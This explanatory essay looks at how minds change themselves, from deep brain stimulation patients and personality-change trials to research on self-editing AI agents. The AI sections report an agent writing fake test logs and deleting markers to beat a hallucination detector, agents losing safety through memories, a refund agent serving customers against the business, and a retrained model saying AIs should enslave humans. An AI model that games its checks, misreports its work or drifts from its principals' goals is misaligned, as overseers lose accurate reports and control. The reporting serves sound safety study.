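Nobody can yet edit a whole mind, but some patients can adjust the activity of a small part of their own brain. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place thin electrodes in the brain and connect them to a battery-powered device under the skin of the chest. The current changes how nearby brain cells behave, and someone can turn it up, down or off. Doctors use the treatment mostly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease. Depending on where the electrodes sit, it can also alter mood, desire and judgement.

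### A patient who could not leave the dial alone

Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues described a 48-year-old woman with an electrode implanted in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain (*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation*, 1986). She could adjust the strength of the current herself. Soon after the operation, according to the account quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), she found that the current also produced erotic sensations. These were strongest when she ran it continuously at 75% of the maximum and added short bursts at full power.

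At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene. She had several episodes of racing heartbeat and developed a sore on the fingertip she used to turn the dial, but she kept going and often tampered with the device to get more current. At times she begged others to limit her access, but after each short break she demanded the device back. Over two years she began having frequent anxiety attacks, felt detached from herself and became almost completely inactive.

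Her case closely parallels that of the wireheading rats that pressed a lever until they starved. A creature that learns from pleasure will repeat whatever produced it. If it can produce the pleasure directly, it learns to do that instead, and it no longer gets a warning when the rest of its life is going badly. *Brain stimulation and reward*, a 1979 review, noted that animals and people sometimes stimulate themselves to exhaustion.

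Drug users build up tolerance and feel terrible afterwards, which partly limits their use. *Wireheading Done Right*, an essay that defends permanent happiness as a goal, argues that electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres seem to avoid both effects, so the pleasure does not fade. The essay also claims that people feel compelled to press the button mainly when they are suffering and can leave it alone when they already feel good. That would fit the case of a woman in chronic pain, but one patient is too few to test the claim.

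She may not have enjoyed most of it, either. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, which describes two patients, found that people will stimulate some brain regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. We therefore can't judge how much someone likes a setting by how often he chooses it.

The woman's compulsion was a disowned flaw, at least when she was asking for limits, and she kept it for years. This counts against the idea that a mind will quickly remove whatever it dislikes about itself. Her tool was much cruder than an upload's would be, since she could change the current but not the craving. An upload could delete the craving, but only during an interval when he wanted to be rid of it.

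### A patient who asked to be a little happier

Another patient's doctor could control his mood in a similar way. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, describes a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. He had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a central part of the brain's reward system. After he came in for a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried several voltages and asked him to rate his feelings from 1 to 10.

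| Voltage | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | none |
| 5 | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They settled on 3 volts, which left him near normal on both. The next day he said he felt fine but asked for a higher setting, because he wanted to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused and told him it might be unhealthy to live in permanent rapture, with no room for his mood to rise and fall. The man gave in and went home. He later stopped attending his check-ups, and the doctors lost track of him.

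At 5 volts, he disliked the feeling of losing control and his anxiety came back, which might have stopped him from going higher. When Portenoy and colleagues tested their patient during stimulation, her left side became weak and numb and her verbal abilities deteriorated, but she kept stimulating herself anyway. A bad reaction to an excessive dose therefore doesn't reliably make people stop.

Her control of the dial may partly explain why she came to harm and he, who had no such control, didn't. But they also had different illnesses and electrodes in different places, and doctors followed her for years, while his request came within a day. Nobody knows how he fared later. The two cases show that access to one's own reward system can lead one person to collapse and another to make a polite request.

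Synofzik and two colleagues discussed the man's request in a 2012 paper. They didn't think raising someone's happiness this way was necessarily unethical, but they objected that nobody had shown it benefits the person and that it is expensive. The device costs about $20,000, and the operation and hospital care cost another $50,000 to $100,000. An upload could make the same change almost for free, so only the first objection would still apply.

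Doctors who use deep brain stimulation for depression disagree about how dangerous it is to stimulate the reward system. Helen Mayberg, a neurologist who pioneered the treatment, told Frank that anyone who does so will end up with patients demanding "more and more current". She targets a different area and says her patients know she has removed something that was bothering them and added nothing. One woman with a past drinking problem went home and waited to feel intoxicated, and Mayberg had to explain that she wouldn't. But the psychiatrist Thomas Schläpfer, who stimulates a pathway in the reward system, says he has never seen hypomania, a mild form of mania, in those patients. If he sets the current too high, the worst they report is a tingling, as if they had drunk too much coffee. Mayberg and Schläpfer are rivals, and each was defending their own method.

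Interviews suggest that patients commonly want more of the elevated mood that brain stimulation can cause. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Patients* reports on 18 people, seven of whom had a hypomanic phase of about two days after a change of settings. Most enjoyed it and wished it had lasted longer, though two found their energy and high spirits a bit too much. In another case, a woman with the same disorder was very happy with her stimulation although her symptoms had not improved. Her doctors would have thought the treatment was working if they had gone by her satisfaction alone.

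### Asking with the current on and off

Doctors can check whether a brain stimulator is affecting a patient's decision by asking for the decision, reversing the setting and asking again. Most changes to a person do not allow this check. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, recommend it when stimulation might affect a patient's choice about further treatment. If the answers agree, Meier and D'Sa would treat the choice as unaffected by the stimulation.

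Ruth, a hypothetical patient, has a brain stimulator that relieves her Parkinson's disease but lowers her mood. With the device on, she refuses a demanding operation that might remove her bowel cancer, but with it off, she feels able to face the operation. She understands her options both times, so she would pass an ordinary test of whether she is competent to decide.

Meier and D'Sa describe a real case in which a stimulator relieved a man's parkinsonism but damaged his judgement so badly that he had to enter a psychiatric hospital. His doctors switched it off to discuss his treatment with him, although this brought back his severe movement problems. With his judgement restored, he chose to have the stimulator on and spend his life in the hospital. He knowingly gave up the ability to reconsider, and an upload might have to make the same sort of decision before a risky edit. But his doctors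 could always switch the device off and ask him again.

We have no special reason to treat a patient's state with the stimulator off as the true one. Some patients can make decisions only when their stimulators are on. Turning the stimulator off also doesn't fully restore the earlier brain, because the electrodes leave scars and long use may cause small lasting changes. Portenoy's patient demanded her device back after breaks from using it, so her craving continued even when the current was off. An upload who returned to a saved copy would lose such a craving, which an off switch might not remove, but he would also lose everything else he had learned since the save.

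### Choosing a different personality

People without implants can try to change themselves by practice. *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?* reports that, on average across many countries, about 60% of young adults want to change their personality. Psychologists usually describe personality by five broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience.

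*Volitional personality trait change* (Hudson and Fraley, 2015) reports two 16-week experiments, which Jarrett (2015) describes in *You can change your personality at will*. In the first experiment, 135 students said how they would like to change and then took a personality test every week. Those who wanted more of a trait tended to gain more of it than the others. Half of the students also had to list three ways of achieving their goal each week, which backfired, probably because they wrote vague things like "be more sociable".

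The second experiment, with 151 students, replaced the lists with coaching in specific steps, such as phoning a named friend to arrange lunch. The students also made plans of the form "if I'm in this situation, I will do that". The coaching helped, but the changes in both experiments were very modest and were measured by the students' own reports. Someone who wants to be outgoing may start to describe himself as outgoing before his friends notice any difference.

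As the students changed, they became less eager to change further. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who fears that each edit will lead to a desire for more. A student who wanted to be less shy seems to have become a little less shy and then lost interest. The German patient, by contrast, asked for more happiness on a day when he already felt fine. Sixteen weeks of small changes can't show what the students would have done if they could have adjusted their personalities directly.

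Effort also limited what they could do. *You Have to Follow through* (Hudson, 2018) tracked 377 people for up to 16 weeks and found that those who more often behaved in ways typical of a trait tended to gain more of it. A person who has to telephone friends for three months to become more sociable has three months to change his mind. If he gives up in the second week, he may have avoided a change he didn't much want. An upload could make the same change within hours, which would leave it much less time to reconsider.

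The largest of these trials, reported in *Changing Personality Traits with the Help of a Digital Personality Change Intervention* (Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021), included 1,523 adults. *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention promote personality change?* describes the coaching. For three months, a chatbot in a smartphone app talked to people twice a day and gave them tasks and feedback aimed at one trait they had chosen. About 27% chose to reduce negative emotions such as anxiety, 26% to become more conscientious and 25% to become more extraverted. People who received the coaching reported more change in their chosen trait than the comparison group did. The participants had signed up to be coached, so they were probably more willing to change than most people.

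### The faults people are slow to give up

Those three goals account for about 77% of the choices, and all other goals, including becoming kinder, share the rest. People wish to change agreeableness and openness less than the other traits, according to *Do people want to change antagonistic personality traits* (2025), a review of the research. Programmes that have made people more outgoing, organised and calm have also had less success in making them more agreeable. If uploads resembled these volunteers, they would remove their anxiety and laziness first and might leave their hostility alone.

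But hostile people aren't necessarily proud of being hostile. *Personality disorder traits* (Sleep, Lamkin and colleagues, 2019) compared the self-ratings of 197 people with ratings by someone who knew them. The two broadly agreed, and people reported more harmful traits in themselves than the other person reported in them. Those with high levels of a harmful trait wanted less of it than they had, but more than people with low levels wanted.

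Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hostile man scores 8 out of 10 for hostility and would like to score 4, while a gentle man scores 2 and would like to score 1. If the hostile man could edit himself, he would go straight to 4. He might then see things as other people at 4 do and want to go down to 2, then 1. His amplification factor would be 0.5, and his hostility would almost disappear. Or he might be content at 4, since that was what he always wanted, and permanently keep a smaller flaw. We can't tell which would happen from a survey taken at one time. The students whose goals faded as they changed are weak evidence that he would stop.

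Hostile people may also find hostility more appealing than others do. *Is Personality Pathology Ego-Syntonic?* (Sharpe, 2022) found that, among 401 people, those with more harmful traits generally rated these traits as more likable, both in themselves and in others. A hostile person might agree that he should be less hostile but still aim for a level his colleagues would find unpleasant.

People with certain harmful traits may be less motivated to change by the damage those traits cause. Hart and colleagues (2026) asked people about their harmful traits, how much their lives were impaired and how much they wanted to change. People with more impairment usually wanted to change more, but this link was weaker in people high in antagonism, which includes hostility and callousness, or psychoticism, which includes strange beliefs and perceptions. In a second study, which measured the impairment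 caused by each trait, the pattern was no longer clear. So the finding might reflect a general reluctance to change more than attachment to any one flaw.

The paranoid man's suspicion overlaps with both traits but isn't quite the same as either. A hostile man can admit his temper drove his friends away, but the paranoid man would say he lost his friends because they were plotting against him. Even an accurate account of the damage might therefore not make him want to change. Like many patients in the Feeling Safe trial, he would probably rather work on his worry or his sleep.

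### When symptoms keep one another going

Removing the worry might do more good than he expects. In the psychologist Denny Borsboom's network theory of mental disorders, symptoms cause one another directly. Worry keeps a man awake, lack of sleep leaves him tired and suspicious, suspicion makes him avoid people, and being alone gives him more time to worry. He may have no underlying illness that causes them all. If the links between the symptoms are strong enough, he has two stable states, health and illness. A small disturbance can move him from one to the other, and he stays there after the disturbance ends.

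A toy version has five symptoms. Each switches on when the pressure on it reaches 3 and off when it drops below 3. The pressure is the stress in the man's life plus, for every other symptom that is on, 0.1 if the links are weak or 0.5 if they are strong. Suppose his stress rises from 2 to 3 and then falls.

| Stress, in order | Weak links | Strong links |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Well | Well |
| 3 | Ill | Ill |
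| 2 | Well | Ill |
| 1 | Well | Ill |
| 0.5 | Well | Well |

*The numbers are invented for illustration.*

With strong links, four active symptoms add 2 to the pressure on the fifth, so the pressure on each symptom is still 4 when stress falls back to 2. The man can recover only if his life becomes much calmer than it was before the crisis. If each link were 0.75, he would stay ill even with no stress.

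If an upload stuck in the ill state at a stress of 2 deleted his insomnia, the other four symptoms would persist. Deleting two symptoms would not be enough either, but if he deleted three, the last two would fade by themselves. He could also clear all five without deleting any by weakening the links from 0.5 to 0.2. An upload who judged each edit separately would see little benefit from the first two deletions and might give up before trying the third.

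By the same arithmetic, testing an edit on a copy could miss the harm it does. Suppose a healthy upload makes himself more sensitive to his own feelings, and this raises the links from 0.1 to 0.5. At a stress of 2 he stays well, and so would a copy that tried the edit for a month. The harm would appear only after the next crisis, when he failed to recover.

It is uncertain how far real minds work like this. The smartphone study found a two-way link between persecutory thoughts and safety behaviours, which fits the theory, but the link was weak. In the toy version, a few weak links don't trap anyone, though many together might have a strong effect. The theory also implies that someone close to the tipping point will take longer to recover from small upsets. Researchers have looked for this slowing in people's daily mood ratings, with mixed results.

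Critics reply that symptoms can occur together because something else causes them all, as a brain tumour can cause both headaches and memory loss. In that case, an upload who deleted his headaches would not improve his memory, and he might stop looking for the tumour because he felt better. Much of the research also compares many people at a single time. It may show that people who sleep badly are more suspicious on average, but not that a bad night makes a particular person suspicious the next day. Testing that requires changing his sleep and measuring his suspicion afterwards. An upload could run this experiment on himself in a week, provided that he didn't edit his suspicion meanwhile and could still trust his own report.

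## What AI systems that edit or retrain themselves have shown

Researchers can save every version of a self-editing AI system, give each one the same test and replay the history from any point. They have done this with programs that rewrite their own code, instructions, memories and training data. Their evidence is better than that of an upload who experiments on himself and has to rely on his own report of the result.

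These systems have much less freedom than the upload. Most consist of a language model and ordinary software that gives it instructions, tools and a memory. The model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which developers usually freeze after training, before the model is put into use. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that let a model already in use adjust its prompts, its memory, small add-on modules called adapters or, in some cases, all its weights. People still write the program that makes these changes, and they usually decide what counts as an improvement.

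Many systems keep what they learn without changing the procedure they learn by, according to *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*. But *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names two systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can edit that procedure. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another exception, Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools during a task. Even Gödel Agent, however, works towards a goal set by a researcher, such as solving maths problems accurately. We can therefore learn more from these experiments about careless editing than about what a mind would do with bad goals of its own.

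### Programs that rewrite their own code

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) built *Gödel Agent*, a program that reads and rewrites its own code while it runs. In each round it can inspect itself, test its performance, change its code or start another round. It can edit the code that carries out these steps, so it can damage its own ability to make repairs.

Gödel Agent became much better at its tasks by rewriting itself. On a set of maths problems in several languages, it got 64% right, compared with 28% for an agent that simply reasoned step by step using the same language model, GPT-3.5. When the researchers lifted their restrictions, Gödel Agent's score rose to 91%, mainly because it had begun using more powerful models.

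Yin and colleagues also ran 100 trials on the maths problems to see how often self-editing went wrong. Performance dropped temporarily in 92 trials, and 14 finished worse than they began. Four ended unexpectedly, typically because the program had changed the part of itself that made improvements and could no longer improve.

In most of the other trials, the program recovered. In at least 74, its performance fell and then returned to its starting level or higher, even assuming that every trial that crashed or finished badly also had a temporary drop. The program could measure its performance on problems with known answers, which helped it recover. The researchers had also built a mechanism to help, which stopped the program when an edit caused an error and passed the error message to the next round. Without that mechanism, the final score was 49% instead of 64%.

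A 4% risk of crashing would also compound over a longer run. If each trial had thirty rounds of editing, the limit in the main experiments, and the risk per round stayed constant, a program that edited itself for 1,000 rounds would have about a 26% chance of never crashing.

Some trials used the Game of 24, in which a player must make 24 from four numbers. In one, the program failed six times to improve its way of playing, then dropped that method, wrote a search program and solved every puzzle. Yin and colleagues also started it with methods of different quality, including one that deliberately gave answers in the wrong format. The program improved more, but more slowly, when it started with a worse method, and it never overtook the version that started with the best one. This looks a little like a basin of attraction, since a bad start didn't send the program out of control. But wherever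 it started, the program could use its score for correct answers as a guide, and an upload trying to become a better person has no such score.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a test in place of the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires. The system is a coding agent that edits its own code and then attempts a set of programming tasks. An archive keeps every version that can still edit code. The next edit can start from any of them, though the system favours versions that scored well and have few descendants. The agent cannot change its language model's weights or the rules for running the archive.

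After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of the tasks in a benchmark called SWE-bench, up from 20% at the start. Two comparison runs did worse. Rong He's *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) gives a best score of 23% for the run that had no archive and always edited the latest working version, and 39% for the run in which the original agent made all the edits to its descendants.

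In a preprint, Rong He reanalyses the public records of these runs and finds that only 49% of the self-editing attempts on SWE-bench produced a working agent. A mind with that success rate and no backups would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving ten edits. The Darwin Gödel Machine survived because it could discard a broken version and go back to an earlier one.

The proportion of attempts that worked rose from 43% in the first half of the run to 55% in the second. We would expect this proportion to fall if each success used up some of the agent's tolerance for change. When the original agent did all the editing, it fell from 42% to 23%. The original agent seems to have become worse at editing its descendants as they grew less like it. An upload who plans to have his repairs made by a copy of himself from his first day could run into the same problem.

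### Improvement without understanding the mistake

The scores may have risen because the agent found and fixed its faults, as expected under the repair argument, or because it made edits more or less blindly and the archive kept the good ones.

Rong He tested whether diagnosing a failure helps the Darwin Gödel Machine fix it. The system usually picks one of the agent's failed tasks at random. A separate model reads the record of that failure and proposes an improvement, which the coding agent then carries out. If the diagnosis matters, the edit should fix the chosen task more often than it fixes the agent's other failed tasks. Among the 145 edits that allowed this comparison, 12 fixed the chosen task, while about 16 would be expected by chance.

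The diagnoses may still have been useful. The edits are meant to be general improvements, and an edit that fixed every failure equally would show no special effect on the chosen failure. But the edits were not very good in general. In the main SWE-bench run, a typical edit fixed about seven tasks out of 58 and broke about six.

Edits like these can still improve an agent over time if something selects the better ones. Rong He estimates that the real effects of the edits had a standard deviation of about 6.4 percentage points. If an agent makes ten edits whose effects follow a bell curve with that spread and an average of zero, the best of them will raise its score by almost ten points on average. In simulations of the whole run, edits with no average benefit produced a typical best score of 51%, close to the actual 50%. The simulations used measurements from the same run, so they show that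 selection could explain the improvement but not that it did.

A single upload who edits himself once a month gets no benefit from selection. For that, he would need to make many copies of himself, test them accurately, and discard most of them. Den Otter's plan to try out settings on copies of himself is closer to what worked than the idea of a wise mind that sees its own faults.

The test also has to be one that the program can't cheat. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, describes an agent that wrote a fake log of tests it had never run. The flaw then compounded, because the log became part of the text the agent was working from, and the agent later took it as evidence that its changes had passed.

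Zhang and colleagues then asked the system to fix its own habit of pretending to use tools. The software added a marker to the record whenever an agent really used a tool, so if the model wrote a marker in its own text, it was faking. The researchers let the system run for 150 rounds and scored each version from 0 to 2.

One version partly solved the problem and scored 1.67 by detecting some invented tool use and removing it from the output. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two edits. It had stopped adding the markers, although its instructions said to leave them alone, so the detector could no longer find invented tool use. Like Eurisko's cheating rule, it raised its score without improving its performance. The researchers discovered this because the archive let them trace every change.

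Zhang and colleagues found that the agent cheated in this way less often when it couldn't see the checking code. An upload can hardly hide a test he wrote from himself, so he would do better to let somebody else write it.

### A wrong rule that survived every revision

Rong He also ran experiments on small language models that revise their own written instructions. In the first, Qwen3-4B answered 180 reasoning questions by following a short list of instructions. It then received one question it had got wrong, with the right answer, and rewrote the list. Some trials began with sound instructions, and others with the same instructions plus three bad rules that the researcher had added.

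| Starting instructions | Score before | Average change after one revision | Revisions that raised the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 79% | −19 points | 4 of 27 |
| With bad rules added | 53% | +5 points | 21 of 28 |

The flawed version usually improved, while the sound one, which had little to gain from a rewrite, usually got worse. On average, the sound version's revisions fixed about ten wrong answers and spoiled about 44 right ones. Many of the spoiled answers had the wrong format or ran past the length limit, and more generous scoring cut the loss to about ten points. In a second experiment, the model could not edit the instruction about length and format, and its score fell by a point at most when it started with sound instructions. This fits the idea that a self-editing system needs a part it can't change, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

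The bad rules had different outcomes. One told the model to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten. When the model encountered a mistake caused by this rule, it usually identified that it had applied the rule where it shouldn't have. In five cases out of six, it restricted the rule and fixed the problem.

Another rule required the model to write counts in words, so it answered "five" when the correct answer was "5". None of twelve revisions fixed this. In six of them, the model wrote that it had failed to follow the rule, although it had followed it exactly. Two revisions stated the rule more firmly. The original prompt required the model to keep its formatting rules, which might explain why the revisions failed, but when Rong He removed that restriction, only one of eleven revisions fixed the fault.

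This is a small example of a stable flaw. The model had the evidence but used the bad rule to judge the mistake. Measured by how strongly the instructions state it, the flaw had an amplification factor above 1 in those two cases. The paranoid man makes the same error when he decides that a friend deceived him because he wasn't suspicious enough.

Performance did not fall in longer runs. In the second experiment, the model revised its instructions eight times and kept a revision only if its score on a separate set of questions didn't fall. Instructions that started with the rounding rule improved by 13 to 15 points on new questions because the model removed the rule. Scores for sound instructions changed by less than a point. Rounding was the only bad rule in these runs, so they show that a model can recover from a fault it can diagnose. Nobody tested whether eight revisions would fix the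 rule the model had misunderstood.

### Memories, tools and working habits

A program can change a great deal without editing its code. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether systems that improve by collecting experience became less safe.

A coding agent built on a large model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through a set of ordinary programming problems three times and wrote down strategies that might help in future. With these strategies in its memory, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights hadn't changed, and nobody had tried to corrupt it. Shao and colleagues suspect that such agents rely on past experience without checking whether it applies. The flaw grew, but two measurements aren't enough to know whether it would have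 kept growing.

In a second experiment, an AI customer service agent dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds, and the researchers tested it every ten. Its safety held steady until round 60 and then collapsed, so a check after round 50 would have found nothing wrong. According to the logs, the agent had recently given a refund to a customer who had no good claim to one, and the customer had rated it highly. The agent then started to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings.

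Memories could also mislead much stronger models. Shao and colleagues wrote by hand 40 sets of past cases in which a simple response had usually pleased people, and followed each set with a request that called for a different response. In one test, the past cases showed a medical assistant doing well by reassuring patients and suggesting deep breathing. When the next patient had been shot, the assistant, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, still suggested deep breathing. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5, repeated what had worked before, against someone's interests, in over 60% of the tests. They never did so without the memories. The researchers designed the tests to be misleading, so the 60% figure doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

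Agents that write their own tools can carry a fault from one task to the next. In another test, researchers gave an agent a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive file, and the agent often wrote a tool for it. They then gave it a similar task in which a malicious file could exploit a carelessly written tool. Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time. The test shows that faults can persist, but not whether they grow, because the researchers didn't follow the tools any further.

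The agents were even worse at judging tools from outside. When Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects, the best model refused to adopt the project only 7% of the time. When they told it to first check whether a project was safe, it refused 69% of the time. So it could often recognise the danger but rarely checked for it unless told to. An upload with excellent judgement might likewise adopt a bad edit because nothing prompted him to examine it.

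The last of these systems began by writing one answer to each programming problem. After 20 rounds of improvement, it wrote three and picked the best. Its refusals of requests for harmful code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and its success at producing such code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%, though nothing about the new procedure looks dangerous. The selection step favoured detailed answers, which is good in most programming but made harmful answers more harmful. If one attempt only printed a message pretending to contact a criminal's server, and another contained working code to do it, the system chose the working code.

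### When the judge is biased, and when it changes

The search for better workflows had scored only programming performance, so nothing stopped safety from slipping. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* calls this selection distortion. In evaluator drift, by contrast, the criteria themselves change. In intent drift, successive updates move an agent's working priorities away from the goals or limits that people gave it. The refund agent is an example, although the shift was sudden. After one well-rated refund, it began to put pleasing customers ahead of the business's interests. The agent that removed its markers doesn't fit evaluator drift so well, since the researchers' criteria stayed the same and the agent tampered with the evidence.

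A fixed evaluator can make a fault spread quickly. Suppose 10% of a system's answers have a fault that looks like a strength, such as unjustified confidence, and the evaluator is twice as likely to approve a faulty answer as a sound one. If the system trains on the approved answers and then produces faulty and sound answers in the same proportions, the odds of a faulty answer double each round.

| Rounds of training | Answers with the fault |
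|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 5 | 78% |
| 10 | 99% |

*The numbers are invented for illustration.*

This is compatible with the result of Tětek and colleagues that a wrong standard does only constant damage. Their agent chooses perfectly by its wrong standard from the start, while this system takes ten rounds to produce the answers its evaluator scores highest. The damage then levels off, because at most every answer can have the fault. Evaluator drift removes that limit, because an evaluator retrained on overconfident answers may start giving high scores to a worse fault.

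Other problems can easily look like drift. Descendants of one system may share a fault because they inherited it or because each separately encountered the same bad data. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* therefore recommends tracing where each change came from and testing the descendants independently. An upload who found that ten of his copies distrusted the same technician would need to do this before treating their agreement as evidence.

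### Training on one's own output

A system can change itself more deeply by producing the data that trains its next version. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text the previous one wrote. The models got steadily worse, which the researchers called model collapse. They lost rare material first, and later versions produced less varied and stranger text.

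Chance alone can cause the first stage. Suppose 1% of a model's texts mention a rare disease, and its successor is trained on a random sample of 100 texts from the model. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 mentions the disease. In that case, the successor has no information about it, and neither will any later model in the line. An upload who rebuilt his personality each year from that year's memories could lose an old friendship in the same way, without deciding to end it.

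The outcome depends on whether the old data is kept. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues noted that earlier experiments had mostly discarded each generation's data when the next arrived. They compared this with keeping the original data and adding each new batch to it. For a simple model that fits a straight line to data, they could calculate the expected error after n generations.

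- If each batch replaces the last, the error is n·σ²d/(T − d − 1).
- If the batches accumulate, the error is at most (π²/6)·σ²d/(T − d − 1).

Here σ² is the amount of random noise in each batch, d is the number of quantities the model uses to make its prediction, and T is the number of examples in a batch. The formulas apply only when T is larger than d + 1.

When each new batch of training data replaces the last, every generation copies its predecessor's error and adds a new one of the same average size. If the batches accumulate instead, the nth batch is only 1/n of the data, so its noise moves the model 1/n as far. The squares of these errors add up, so the total squared error is proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The same sum limits an upload's total risk when he makes each test stricter than the last.

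Suppose σ² = 1, d = 10 and T = 111, so that one generation has an error of 0.1.

| Generation | Each batch replaces the last | Batches accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.163 |
| Any later generation | Grows without limit | Below 0.165 |

In the earlier equation for the size of a flaw, both columns have an amplification factor of 1, but d, the new error that each edit adds, stays the same in the first column and shrinks towards zero in the second. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also found that accumulating data prevented collapse in experiments with models of text, images and molecules.

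Keeping old training data while adding new data reduces random error but does much less to correct a consistent bias. If a paranoid man keeps all his diaries, the sane early entries will slow his decline. But if he adds a thousand suspicious entries for each sane one, the sane ones will hardly count. Collapse also doesn't necessarily make a model dangerous. A model that has lost information about a rare disease is less useful, but it may be no more prone to harmful behavior.

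Shao and colleagues directly measured models' willingness to do harm. They trained two models with seven billion weights each for 200 steps, using a method in which a model sets itself programming tasks, tries to solve them and learns from the results. Every ten steps, they tested how often the models responded safely to harmful requests. The rate of safe responses trended downwards throughout, even though the training data contained nothing openly harmful. This is the clearest case here of a flaw that grows gradually over many rounds. In the experiments where successive models learned from their predecessors' outputs, by contrast, traits mostly faded or stayed level. One likely reason for the difference is that the self-training rewarded success at programming, while the models in the other experiments mostly copied.

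### Narrow changes with wide effects

The breakdown argument depends partly on the claim that changing one part of a mind disturbs the rest. This sometimes happens in language models. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. They then tested it on a selected set of questions about other subjects. The original model gave no harmful or hostile answers, but the retrained model gave them about a fifth of the time, and some of its answers said that AIs should enslave humans.

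The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. So the model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that deceives people, and this affected far more than its code. Shao and colleagues note that Betley's group chose those examples deliberately, whereas the faults in self-improving agents arose without anyone selecting bad data. The experiment also involved only one round of training, so it shows that a flaw can spread across topics, but not whether it would grow from one edit to the next. An upload might take it as a warning against an edit that made him slightly more willing to lie at work.

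A trait can also pass from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any list that broke strict format rules and trained a second model on the rest. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Harmful tendencies passed between models in the same way.

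The trait largely failed to pass between models with different origins. This offers little protection to a system that retrains itself, since each version usually descends from the one before. A careful inspector could read every line of the new training data and find only numbers. The experiment shows that a trait can survive being copied, which is enough for a flaw to be stable, but it would take several generations to learn whether the trait gets stronger.

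### Repairs from outside

Shao and colleagues tried to undo the damage they had found. They told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision each time. For the system that wrote three answers and picked one, they added an instruction to consider safety when picking.

| What had changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | Refusals after the repair | Share of the loss recovered |
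|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Way of working | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

The researchers also gave one of the self-trained models some extra safety training, which raised its share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%. All three systems recovered a little, but none returned to its original level. These were quick fixes, so a more serious effort might do better. The simplest remedy for a bad memory would be to delete it, but the agent would lose its collected skills as well as its carelessness.

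AI systems have had more success repairing other models. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that AI systems working as researchers had mitigated all ten of the alignment failures they were assigned, which are cases where a model behaves in a way its developers didn't intend. This is good evidence that AI systems can find and apply remedies for such failures.

But the AI researchers were repairing other models, not themselves, and people had decided what counted as a failure and how to test for it. The small model that misread its own rule about numbers had to work out which of its instructions was at fault, and it concluded instead that it had failed to obey them. An AI researcher that shared a fault with the model it was repairing might make the same mistake, and a test that people had set in advance would be the most likely way to detect it.
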